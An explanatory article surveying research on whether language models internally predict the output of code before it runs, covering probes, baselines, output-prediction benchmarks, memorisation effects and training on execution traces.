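# Whether language models internally predict the outputs of code they write before executing it

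## What does it mean for a model to predict its code's output before running it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers now routinely connect these models to a code interpreter, which runs the programs a model writes and returns their output to it as text. Programmers usually have some expectation of what a line of code will print when they write it. A language model may similarly encode a prediction of the output in the numbers it computes while writing the code, or it may write correct code without representing the output until the interpreter returns it.

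How much there is to expect depends on the program. Here are three short ones in Python:

```python
print(sum(n * n for n in range(1, 11)))     # 385
print(sorted([7, 2, 9, 4]))                 # [2, 4, 7, 9]
print(hashlib.sha256(open("data.csv", "rb").read()).hexdigest())  # 64 characters
```

The first program adds the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. The second sorts a short list. The third computes a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of a file whose contents the model has never seen.

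### One cycle of writing, running and reading

Suppose a user asks for the sum of the squares. The model turns the conversation so far into one next token, and the single run through all its layers that does this is a forward pass. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write out the step. In simplified form it is:

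`state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output`

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's vector separately. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state. "Activations" is the general word for these vectors. The small model studied in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so a thirty-token program produces 1,080 hidden states.

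The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. One token is added to the text, and the next forward pass begins. The model writes all of its code this way, by calculating with its weights, which are the numbers set during training.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own". The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Other software carries out the request and sends back the output. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude typically makes one call to create a Python file and another to run it with a shell command. The stream of events then pauses while the command runs, and the result arrives as one block containing the printed output, any error messages, and a return code that is 0 if the run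 succeeded.

Once the output "385" is in the context, later hidden states will contain it because attention can copy it from earlier tokens. Only hidden states from before the output arrives can be evidence of a prediction. Even these need a check, because models often write down the output they expect. A comment such as "should print 385" is an explicit prediction, and hidden states after it may only repeat what it says.

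### What anyone could know in advance

The first program's text fully determines its result. A model could recall 385, since the sum is a common textbook example. It could also apply the formula n(n+1)(2n+1)/6, which for n = 10 gives 10 × 11 × 21 / 6, or keep a running total (1, 5, 14, 30, 55 and so on). Finding 385 in the activations would not show which method the model used.

The sorted list is different because every element of the answer already appears in the program, and only the order is new. A model might represent part of the answer, such as that it starts with 2 and has four elements, without yet representing the rest.

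The model cannot predict the value of the hash. SHA-256 returns 64 hexadecimal characters for any file, and a predictor that hasn't seen the contents can expect to guess each character correctly no more than one time in sixteen, unless the file has a well-known hash, as the empty file does. Even with the contents in view, computing the hash takes 64 rounds for each block of data, and each round uses the output of the one before. That is probably far more sequential work than one forward pass through 36 layers allows. Much about the run is still predictable, including that the output will have 64 characters and that the command will succeed if the file exists.

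Real tool use probably involves more of the harder programs. Anthropic says Claude answers simple arithmetic directly and runs code for large numbers, calculations with many steps, and file analysis. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model writes a random number to a file and later squares it, and the number can't be determined from the program's text. A study that finds predictions for short, self-contained programs may therefore overstate how often models predict outputs in real tool use.

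The hash also illustrates the difference between value prediction and outcome prediction, which is important for interpreting much of the evidence. Value prediction is a representation of the specific result a program will return, such as 385. Outcome prediction is a representation of a coarse fact about the result, such as whether the tests will pass. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, looked for representations of four such facts while models edited real software: whether the code parses, whether it passes its tests, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether an edit has broken a test that used to pass.

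A pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit of information, while identifying 385 among the whole numbers below 1,000 takes about ten bits. A model can also correctly predict whether its code will pass without predicting any output value. Di Cicco read hidden states at the last token of the problem statement, before the model had written any code, and could predict fairly well whether the code would pass. That signal may be closer to an estimate of how hard the problem is for the model than to a prediction of the code's output.

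### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

The sentence "the model predicts its code's output" can mean at least four things.

1. The model can state the output when someone asks. A test of behaviour is enough here: show the model a program and an input, withhold the interpreter, and compare its answer with the true one, as the benchmark CRUXEval does for short Python functions. It matters whether the model gives a direct answer or first writes out a chain of thought, because written reasoning lets it work through the program line by line on the page.

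2. The model's hidden states hold the value while it reads a finished program. Researchers have to recover the value from states computed before any answer appears, and they have to do so better than suitable baselines would.

3. The hidden states hold the value or the outcome while the model is still writing. The states must now come from before the code is complete, and the labels from running the completed code afterwards. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, worked in this way with a model that writes short programs for a simulated robot. Their model always took its most probable next token, so its continuation was fixed. Where software draws tokens partly at random, an early hidden state can at best hold a forecast over several possible programs.

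4. The model uses the information. Only an intervention can show this: someone changes the hidden state and observes a change in what the model does.

The first claim does not imply the others, because a correct answer to "what does this print?" shows that the model can predict the output, but not that it did so while writing the code. The question starts new forward passes with the question in context, and the model may work out 385 only then. When the same model writes the same line inside a tool call, nothing prompts it to do the sum, and the interpreter is about to do it anyway.

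Recovering an answer from a hidden state also doesn't show that the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, distinguish "availability", when an outside classifier can recover the answer from a hidden state, from "readiness", when the model's own remaining layers can turn it into output. They found that availability often appeared several layers before readiness, and that in some programs readiness never appeared.

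### Probes and AUC

Researchers usually read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. To probe for test outcomes, they typically have the model attempt a few hundred programming tasks. For each task, they save a hidden state h, then run the tests and label the attempt pass or fail. They fit a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b, so that the score w·h + b is high for passes and low for failures. This probe is linear because its score is a weighted sum plus a constant. They then use it to score tasks it has not seen.

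The common measure of success is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three programs pass, with probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fail, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a passing program with a failing one. The passing program has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

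Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In one of the two benchmarks that Silva and colleagues used, the code parsed in more than 92% of cases. Always predicting "parses" would be right that often but have an AUC of only 0.5. The probes for this property had AUCs below 0.60.

Value prediction involves more than two classes, and researchers usually report accuracy instead. Chen and colleagues limited the number of classes to eleven by using only programs whose answer is a single digit. Ten classes represent the digits, and the eleventh is for states from which no digit can be recovered.

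A probe's failure to find information in a model is weak evidence that the information is absent. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy does not support, and a linear probe in particular will miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

### Why a probe needs baselines

A probe may succeed for reasons other than a prediction inside the model. One common check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. When Silva and colleagues did this, their scores fell to 0.50. This check catches a faulty set-up in which a probe would score well on anything, but it is a weak test. Random labels have no pattern that carries over to unseen tasks, so even a very powerful probe should score 0.50.

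Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a more demanding version for grammar. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. The same words recur in the test data, so a probe can do well on this control task, but only by memorising the labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the second, although both were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, points out that it is less clear how to build such controls for properties of whole sentences. The same difficulty applies to a program's output, because it belongs to no single token.

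The probe's accuracy may also come from surface features of the task. Di Cicco found that prompt length alone predicts whether the model's code will pass, with an AUC of 0.657. The probe on hidden states reached 0.881, and still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden state that varied linearly with length, so most of the signal does not come from length. It could still come from another simple property of the task, such as its topic or difficulty, which this correction does not remove.

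Position in the text can have the same effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state copied out of a chain of thought will lead a model to recover the answer. States from early in the chain do so more often. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so the control probe can still use position. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

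The hardest possibility to exclude is that the probe does the computation itself. Suppose a linear probe is trained on programs that sum the squares from 1 to n, with n between 1 and 20, and has one class for each total. The hidden state surely contains n, because n appears in the program's text. The probe can then learn to map 10 to 385 and 9 to 285, and reach perfect accuracy even though the model has added nothing. Using a simple probe doesn't prevent this, but varying the programs does, if the same n leads to different answers and different programs share an answer. Chen and colleagues varied the loop body, the number of iterations and the starting values. Jin and Rinard instead changed the meanings of the programming language's commands and trained new probes on the same hidden states.

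The hash is a useful negative control. If a probe can predict the first hexadecimal character of an unseen file's digest more accurately than chance (one in sixteen), the experiment is leaking information about the digest.

### Testing for use

None of these baselines shows that the model does anything with the information. One way to find out is to delete it. If w is the direction a linear probe reads, the method that Barez and colleagues describe as amnesic probing replaces the hidden state h with

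`h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w`

Deleting the component of h = (3, 4) along w = (1, 0) gives (0, 4) and leaves the rest of h intact. If the model's behaviour then changes, the deleted component probably mattered. Belinkov reports a study in which removing properties that probes had detected with high accuracy did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much. However, unchanged behaviour does not show that the component was unused, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

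The other way is to run the model on the sum up to 10 and on the sum up to 9, replace the part of the second run's hidden state that the probe reads with the same part from the first run, and see whether the answer changes from 285 to 385. Chen and colleagues test for readiness in a similar way. They copy a whole hidden state into a prompt that contains the question but no code, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model gives the right answer, those layers can decode it from the state, which is more than a probe shows, though the model might not rely on that state in an ordinary run.

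An interpreter complicates both tests because it supplies the final answer, which will be 385 whatever the model expected. Any effect of that expectation would have to appear in whether the model calls the interpreter at all, in the code or checks it writes before the call, or in how it responds when the returned number differs from the one encoded in its activations.

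## How well do models predict a program's output when asked?

In 2021, Austin, Odena and colleagues collected short Python problems to test whether large language models could write code. To find out whether models that could write such programs also understood them, they gave models finished programs and asked what each would return on a particular input. Even their best models usually failed. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also summarises early work as finding that models struggled to execute code accurately, but that writing out intermediate steps helped.

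### CRUXEval

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) made output prediction a standard test. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the output it produces. A language model, Code Llama 34B, wrote the functions. Gu and colleagues gave it the name of a built-in method, such as `str.zfill`, which pads a string with zeros, and asked it to write a function using that method and to suggest five inputs for the function. This produced 102,000 functions from 69 string, list and dictionary methods.

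They then filtered the functions, aiming to keep only those that a good programmer could run in their head in about a minute, without notes. A function had to be 75 to 300 characters long, finish within two seconds without an error, and give the same result every time. It could not import other code or use decimal numbers, and most integer operations had to involve at least one number no larger than 3. The 800 functions are a random sample of those that passed.

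Each function is used for two tasks. In output prediction, the model completes a line of the form `assert f(input) == ??`. In input prediction, the model is given the output and has to find any input that produces it. Python runs the completed line, so an answer with the right value counts as correct however the model formats it.

One of the paper's examples, slightly simplified, is this function:

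```python
def f(s):
    s = s.rstrip("a")
    s = s.rstrip("e")
    return s
```

The function's first line uses `rstrip("a")`, which removes every "a" at the end of a string. For the input "xxxxaaee", this removes nothing because the string ends in "e". The second line then removes both e's, so the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which is what the function would return if its two lines were in the opposite order. Yet when GPT-4 had to find an input that gives "xxxxaa", it correctly produced "xxxxaae".

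### Direct answers and chains of thought

GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81.9% when it wrote a chain of thought first. When the model answers directly, its activations must already contain enough information to choose the first token of the answer. With a chain of thought, it can write that `s` is still "xxxxaaee" after the first line, read that back through attention, and then work on the second line alone, so each forward pass has less to compute.

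Answers given without written reasoning are better evidence about silent prediction than step-by-step answers, because they show roughly how much a model can work out in its forward passes. If a model must write out the steps to find an output, its activations probably won't contain that output when it writes a tool call, unless it has already written the steps.

Even a direct answer can take several forward passes, because most outputs are longer than one token. The correct answer "xxxxaa" and GPT-4's answer "xxxx" begin the same way, so the model may not have computed what happens to the a's until it had written the x's. A correct direct answer therefore doesn't show that any single hidden state held the whole output.

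Chain of thought raised Code Llama 34B's scores on both tasks and GPT-3.5's only on output prediction, but it didn't raise Code Llama 13B's on either. All three models also answered many items correctly without a chain of thought but incorrectly with one. GPT-4 with a chain of thought still got 54 of the 800 outputs wrong in all ten attempts. On one of the simplest programs, it treated 6,173 as less than 1,000.

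### Writing code and predicting its output

Training a model to write better code does not necessarily make it better at predicting what code does. WizardCoder 34B is a version of Code Llama 34B trained further on material derived from GPT models. This training raised its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from 53.7% to 73.2%. Gu and colleagues found no comparable gain on CRUXEval, either for WizardCoder or for Phind, another descendant of Code Llama. Phi-1, a much smaller model, beat most of the larger ones on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval.

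Among models without this kind of training, those that were better at writing code also tended to be better at predicting outputs. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a benchmark built from programming-contest problems, also reports a correlation of 0.89 across models between scores on the two tasks. Both abilities probably depend on general competence with code, but developers can improve one without the other. A working program is therefore only weak evidence that the model that wrote it could have predicted its output.

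### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The strongest models now saturate CRUXEval at their default settings. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested models on 684 CRUXEval functions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each predicted 99.1% of the outputs correctly, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano predicted 96.8%. The default settings may have let the models reason before they answered, so these results can't be treated as direct-answer scores.

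Direct answers have been less accurate. Lam and colleagues showed 17 models two worked examples and limited each response to 200 tokens. The best on CRUXEval were Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 71.5% and GPT-4o at 71.3%, both released in 2024. Chen and colleagues tested smaller open models, with about seven billion parameters, on 200 CRUXEval functions. DeepSeek-Coder got 45.5% right, CodeLlama 36.5% and Llama 2 17.5%. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so researchers often use open models of about this size. Because these three get most CRUXEval outputs wrong when answering directly, failing to find predictions in them with a probe may be weak evidence about stronger models.

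Reasoning does not always help small models predict a program's output. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of four small Qwen and Gemma models and found neither consistently better. A model in non-thinking mode can still explain its steps in the visible response, so it is not necessarily answering directly. Training also matters. Code World Model, which was trained on records of running programs, scores 85.0%, according to *Debugging code world models* (2026).

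LiveCodeBench's execution task has the same form as CRUXEval's, but people wrote the programs. They came from a pool of about 2,000 correct solutions to contest problems on the website LeetCode. Removing those with heavy arithmetic or very long runs left 479 samples from 85 problems. In Lam and colleagues' direct-answer test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.8% on these samples and GPT-4o scored 64.5%.

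Those scores are too old to show whether the strongest models of 2026 have also saturated this task, but they probably have, at least when they reason first. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark that takes some of its problems from LiveCodeBench and is designed to test more than outputs. GPT-5 predicted about 95% of the outputs correctly.

### Questions about values inside the program

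A model may reach the right output by a shortcut, without working out what happens at each step. REval, which Junkai Chen and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to check for this. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists REval's four tasks as predicting whether a given line runs, which line runs next, what value a variable has, and what the program outputs. REval also has a consistency score, which penalises a correct answer if the model failed an earlier task that the answer depends on. *CodeSense* (2025) extended questions about behaviour within a function to real-world Python, C and Java code.

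CoRE also checks whether a model gives the same answer for different programs that do the same thing. Gao and colleagues took 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and had seven models write solutions. They kept solutions that passed the tests, contained enough branching, and differed enough in wording. This left 255 programs, about four per problem. Language models then used recordings of the programs' execution to write 243 questions about intermediate values, and human experts checked the questions.

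In one sample question, a loop replaces each number in a list, after the first, with (number × factor + previous number) mod 10. For the list [1, 5, 9] and a factor of 2, the model has to give the value assigned to the second element, which is (5 × 2 + 1) mod 10, or 1.

The table gives the results for six of the eight models. "Direct" means that the prompt did not ask for step-by-step work.

| Model | Outputs, direct | Intermediate values, direct | Intermediate values, chain of thought |
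|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.4% | 19.0% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 95.7% | 9.7% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86.8% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 89.8% | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen-3 | 53.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5 scored 84.6% on a stricter measure, which requires correct outputs for every version of a problem's program. Gao and colleagues call the contrast between its scores on outputs and on intermediate values "superficial execution", and conclude that models often get the output right without following the program.

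The table supports that conclusion less well than it appears to. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well on intermediate values without a chain-of-thought prompt as with one. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, so its rise from 9.7% to 67.6% with the chain-of-thought prompt is unlikely to reflect only what it could compute. The direct prompt may have led some models to give the function's final output instead of the intermediate value, or to answer in a form that the scoring did not accept. With chain of thought, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68%, which suggests that roughly the same third of the questions is hard or ambiguous for all of them.

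*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) compares models more directly, by switching reasoning on and off. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard contest problems. Each case has four questions: the output for an input that leads to a short run, the output for one that leads to a longer run, and the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and just after it. One of the programs contains this loop, rewritten here with simpler names:

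```python
zeros = ones = total = 0
for ch in s:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
```

For the input "00110", the total goes through 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9, so the answer is 9. The longer input is "01" repeated 501 times, and the answer is 251,502. A model could run all 1,002 steps or use a pattern. The zeros add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, which sums to 250,500, and each of the 501 ones adds 2. As with the sum of squares, a correct answer doesn't show which method the model used.

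The benchmark tested three models both ways:

| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
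| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The scores without reasoning are close to direct-answer scores because the prompt asked only for the predicted text in a fixed format, and the models mostly complied. GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception because its lowest setting in this test, "minimal", may have allowed a little reasoning. At that setting, even this model missed more than half of the outputs for short runs. On programs of this difficulty, then, models get most of their correct predictions by reasoning in text.

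The near-zero scores for variables should be interpreted more cautiously, because a model had to give every requested variable correctly and in a structured format. It could fail even if its activations held some of the values. The long-run and short-run questions also differ in more than length, because a new input can change which branches run and how large the numbers become. In an analysis that adjusted for such differences between tasks and models, neither the number of steps nor the amount of data a program held clearly predicted errors.

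Code from a real library was harder still. On 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and no other setting got any right.

### Memory and guessing

Gu and colleagues published CRUXEval's programs together with their answers, so later models may have seen both in training. Spiess and colleagues tested for this by changing each input in ten ways while keeping its type. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.4%. Eleven open models lost only about one point on average, so the new inputs can't be much harder than the originals, and much of GPT-5.2's original score probably came from memorized answers.

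In a second experiment, Spiess and colleagues kept the original inputs but renamed the variables or rearranged the code without changing what it does. GPT-5.2's accuracy still fell to about 76%, as one would expect if it had partly relied on remembering the exact text. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) also found lower accuracy after small changes to CRUXEval programs.

The models ran at their default settings, which makes their scores harder to compare. On the changed inputs, GPT-5 Nano scored 96.6%, while the newer and larger GPT-5.2 scored 79.6%. GPT-5 Nano may have reasoned more before answering, in which case GPT-5.2's score would be closer to a direct-answer score. But a difference in reasoning between the models would not explain why GPT-5.2 did much better on the original inputs than on the changed ones.

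Memory doesn't explain everything, however. GPT-5.2 gave the correct output for every input on 56% of the programs, compared with the roughly 10% expected if its errors had been spread at random. Its errors were concentrated in particular programs, which suggests that the model could execute some programs reliably but not others.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) records when each problem was released, and found that several models did worse on LeetCode problems released after their training data ended. The pattern extended to the execution task. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) makes a more specific check by altering a program so that its output changes, then counting how often a model gives the original program's output. That answer, which is always wrong, suggests that the model either remembered the original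 or overlooked the change.

A model can also be right by guessing. Some CRUXEval functions have only two possible outputs, such as True and False, so a random guess between them would be right half the time. In the October 2026 results, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning did about as well on long runs (13.0%) as on short ones (12.2%). Longer runs should be harder for a model that is executing the code, so many of its correct answers may have been outputs that are easy to guess.

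Besides the code itself, models evidently use names and comments that describe what it should do. CRUXEval calls every function `f`, whereas LiveCodeBench's programs keep their original descriptive names. When Lam and colleagues replaced names with generic ones, direct-answer accuracy fell by 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 16.8. Misleading comments, which don't affect execution, lowered scores by an average of 13.5 points across both sets.

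Models can also fail to predict that a program will crash. Some of the inputs that Spiess and colleagues changed made the program raise an error instead of returning a value. GPT-5 Nano named the right error in 72.0% of these cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 48.6%, and GPT-5.2 in only 14.8%. The prompt asked for a return value, so the models may have supplied a plausible one to comply. Still, Gemini 3 Pro missed about half of these errors despite predicting values almost perfectly, so a model that predicts values well may not predict even a coarse outcome such as whether code will crash.

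### Given programs and a model's own

In all of these tests, the model reads a program it did not write in that conversation. Its own code may be easier to predict. Gao and colleagues found that models usually did best on programs from their own model family, and OpenAI's models scored 98.2% on code written by OpenAI models. Familiar style may be one reason, but models from other families usually got their second-best scores on OpenAI's code, so those programs may also have been easier to follow.

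Most of the benchmarks also use programs that work as intended, while a model's first attempt often doesn't. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) comes closer to real use. It used language models to write 20 solutions to each contest problem and kept all of them, including the wrong ones, for output prediction.

A model that has just written a program can also predict the program's output from its purpose, without executing the code. LiveCodeBench tests this in a separate task that gives the model a problem description and an input but no program. Across models, scores on that task have a correlation of 0.96 with scores on the execution task. The two kinds of prediction differ when the code has a bug. If a user wants to remove every "a" and "e" from the end of a string and a model writes the `rstrip` function above, a prediction based on the purpose would be "xxxx", GPT-4's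 wrong answer, while the interpreter would return "xxxxaa".

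## What does training on execution traces add, and where does simulated execution fail?

Language models learn about code mostly from the text of programs, which seldom records the values that variables take when the programs run. Developers can supply those values by running many programs, recording what happens at each line, and training a model on the recordings. This makes models much better at working out a program's result when they write out the steps. There is mixed evidence on whether it also helps them work out the result in their activations, without writing the steps.

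### How a run becomes training text

Apart from its names, this function is an example in both *Debugging code world models* and the paper on the model it examines:

```python
def grow(start, rounds):
    total = start
    for k in range(rounds):
        total += total * k
    return total
```

Python can report each event in a run, such as a new line or a return, to a recording program. In simplified form, the execution trace for `grow(1, 3)` is:

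```
line that runs              effect
total = start               total = 1
for k in range(rounds)      k = 0
total += total * k          total = 1 (no change)
for k in range(rounds)      k = 1
total += total * k          total = 2
for k in range(rounds)      k = 2
total += total * k          total = 6
for k in range(rounds)      the loop ends
return total                returns 6
```

The training text contains the function, the call and then the trace. The model learns by predicting each next token, so it has to predict which line runs next and what values the variables then hold. The interpreter provides the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Given a new function and input, the trained model can write the whole trace itself and read the output off the last line. Each step is small. For example, to get from a total of 2 to a total of 6, the model only has to look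 up `total` and `k` and compute 2 + 2 × 2.

### From scratchpads to Code World Model

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, called such written steps a scratchpad. Models failed to predict the outputs of programs they could write, and the researchers suggested that this was because a model has a fixed number of layers and so can't spend more computation on a harder program before it answers. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on simple synthetic programs. It correctly predicted 20% of the outputs when it answered directly and 41.5% when it wrote a trace.

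Traces of more realistic programs helped only once there were enough of them. After training on 374 programming tasks, the model predicted all three test outputs correctly on 5.1% of new tasks when it wrote out traces and 10.3% when it answered directly. Nye and colleagues then had the model write about 17,000 more programs, both correct and incorrect, and recorded their execution. Training on this extra data raised the score with traces to 17.3% but lowered the score for direct answers to 5.1%. Adding traces from other sources raised the score with traces to 26.6%.

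Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, traced about 300,000 Python functions with an average of six inputs each and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 37.8% on CRUXEval, the benchmark of short Python functions. Fine-tuning on direct answers raised the score to 49.3%, and fine-tuning on traces that list only the changed variables raised it to 79.7%.

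Small errors add up over a trace. One version of the model, which kept only the current state after each step, predicted 96.3% of individual states correctly but only 73.3% of the final outputs. The runs it got right took 8.3 steps on average, and 0.963 to the power of 8.3 is about 0.73, so the error rate per step roughly accounts for the drop. The model can stay correct for much longer when the steps are easy. On a program that simulates a four-bit binary counter, the same version made 14,055 correct predictions in a row, probably because the counter repeats a few simple operations.

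*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) moved traces from fine-tuning into an earlier and much larger stage of training. The team first trained its Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and 64 layers, on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. They then trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, about 30% of which came from execution traces and records of coding agents at work. The traces covered more than 120 million Python functions, as well as contest solutions and the tests of real software projects.

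The 3 million agent records contain the commands an agent issued and what the computer returned. The team trained Code World Model to predict both, leaving out a random half of the returned text, so the model has had direct practice at predicting what a tool will return. In one example in *CWM*, the model writes a program for a contest problem, writes down the answer it predicts for each of several test inputs, and then runs the program to compare. The team had not trained it specifically to do this. The example doesn't show what the model's activations held before it wrote those answers down.

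### Do traces improve direct answers?

Two small tests found little sign that training a model to write execution traces improves the answers it gives without writing them, as it should if the training taught the model to simulate programs silently. Nye and colleagues trained models to do long addition with a scratchpad, then trained them to give the sum directly. These models did no better than ones that had never used a scratchpad. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues made traces 10% of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on CRUXEval, apparently without letting it write traces. Its score rose from 36.4% to 38.8%, compared with 41.8% when direct-answer examples made up the same share of the data.

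A larger experiment in *CWM* seems to point the other way. Adding traces to the training of 8-billion-parameter models increased their CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%. But those models may have written out some steps before answering. In the same paper, Code World Model scores 83.4% on CRUXEval with its reasoning mode off and 66.6% when it has to answer without a chain of thought, so "no reasoning" evidently did not always mean a direct answer.

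Training on traces also did little to help models write code. The 8-billion-parameter models scored 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Nye and colleagues' model solved 54% of programming tasks after trace training, compared with 62% for the original model. Predicting what code does and writing code that works again appear to be separable skills, since training on the first did not improve the second.

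### Jumping straight to the result

A debugger lets programmers pause a program at a chosen line and inspect its variables. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained language models to imitate one. The model receives a program, its current state and a command, and predicts the state that follows. Commands can advance the program by one line, or jump to the function's return or to a breakpoint, which is a line the user names. They made the training data from the same kind of recordings as before, but removed the steps that each jump skips. They then fine-tuned Code World Model on 50 billion tokens of this data.

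In the example above, a jump from the start of `grow(1, 3)` to its return skips eight lines, so the model has to produce 6 without writing any of the values in between. As with a direct answer, its activations must either carry out the loop's steps or reach the same result by a shortcut.

The table compares CRUXEval output scores for the fine-tuned debugger and the original Code World Model.

| Model | How it reaches the output | Score |
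|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | single step to the return, in trace format | 58.1% |
| Code World Model | direct answer, in ordinary format | 66.6% |
| Neural debugger | jump to the return | 77.9% |
| Neural debugger | jump to a breakpoint on the return line | 83.2% |
| Code World Model | full trace | 87.7% |
| Code World Model | reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% |

Beck and colleagues compare their 77.9% with the 58.1% in the first row, a gain of 19.8 points. Some of that gain probably comes from familiarity with the format, since the original model did better when it answered in the ordinary way. The gain is 11.3 points over the 66.6% in the second row. The breakpoint score is also somewhat inflated, because the command identifies the line that returns the result, and the answer lists all the local variables, so the model may write other useful values before the one that is scored.

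Even so, a 64-layer model learned to predict more than three quarters of these outputs without writing the steps. A model with only 1.8 billion parameters trained from scratch on debugger data reached 48.0% with the return command and 57.7% with the breakpoint. Models without this training may be able to do the same, but the debugger's scores aren't evidence that they do.

The models were less accurate when they skipped more of a run, and accuracy fell faster for the small model. Beck and colleagues varied the share skipped by showing the models the true states for the first part of a run and having them jump over the rest. Most of the errors were in the values of variables and in returned results. The models were much more reliable at predicting which line the program would reach.

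Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in two models, one trained to predict the state only one line ahead and the other trained to predict states up to ten lines ahead:

| Prediction | Model trained on one line ahead | Model trained on one to ten lines ahead (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Next line to run | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| Values of variables | 97.7% | 66.8% |

A model can thus predict roughly how a run will go without predicting the values it will produce. This resembles the difference between outcome prediction and value prediction, and it suggests that coarse facts about a run should be detectable in the activations further in advance than exact results.

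Even a coarse outcome, such as whether a program stops, can be hard to predict without written reasoning. *CWM* includes a test with 230 programs, half of which never stop running. Code World Model scored 37% with direct answers and 94% with reasoning, while answering "it stops" every time would score 50%. The direct score may slightly understate how well the model recognises endless loops, because to get credit for a program that never stops, it also had to name an input that makes the program run forever.

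### Why strings cause so many errors

Code World Model still makes mistakes when it writes every step. In *Debugging code world models*, it scored 85.0% on CRUXEval with full traces. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions, which implies that the model failed on about 23% of string outputs and 7% of all others.

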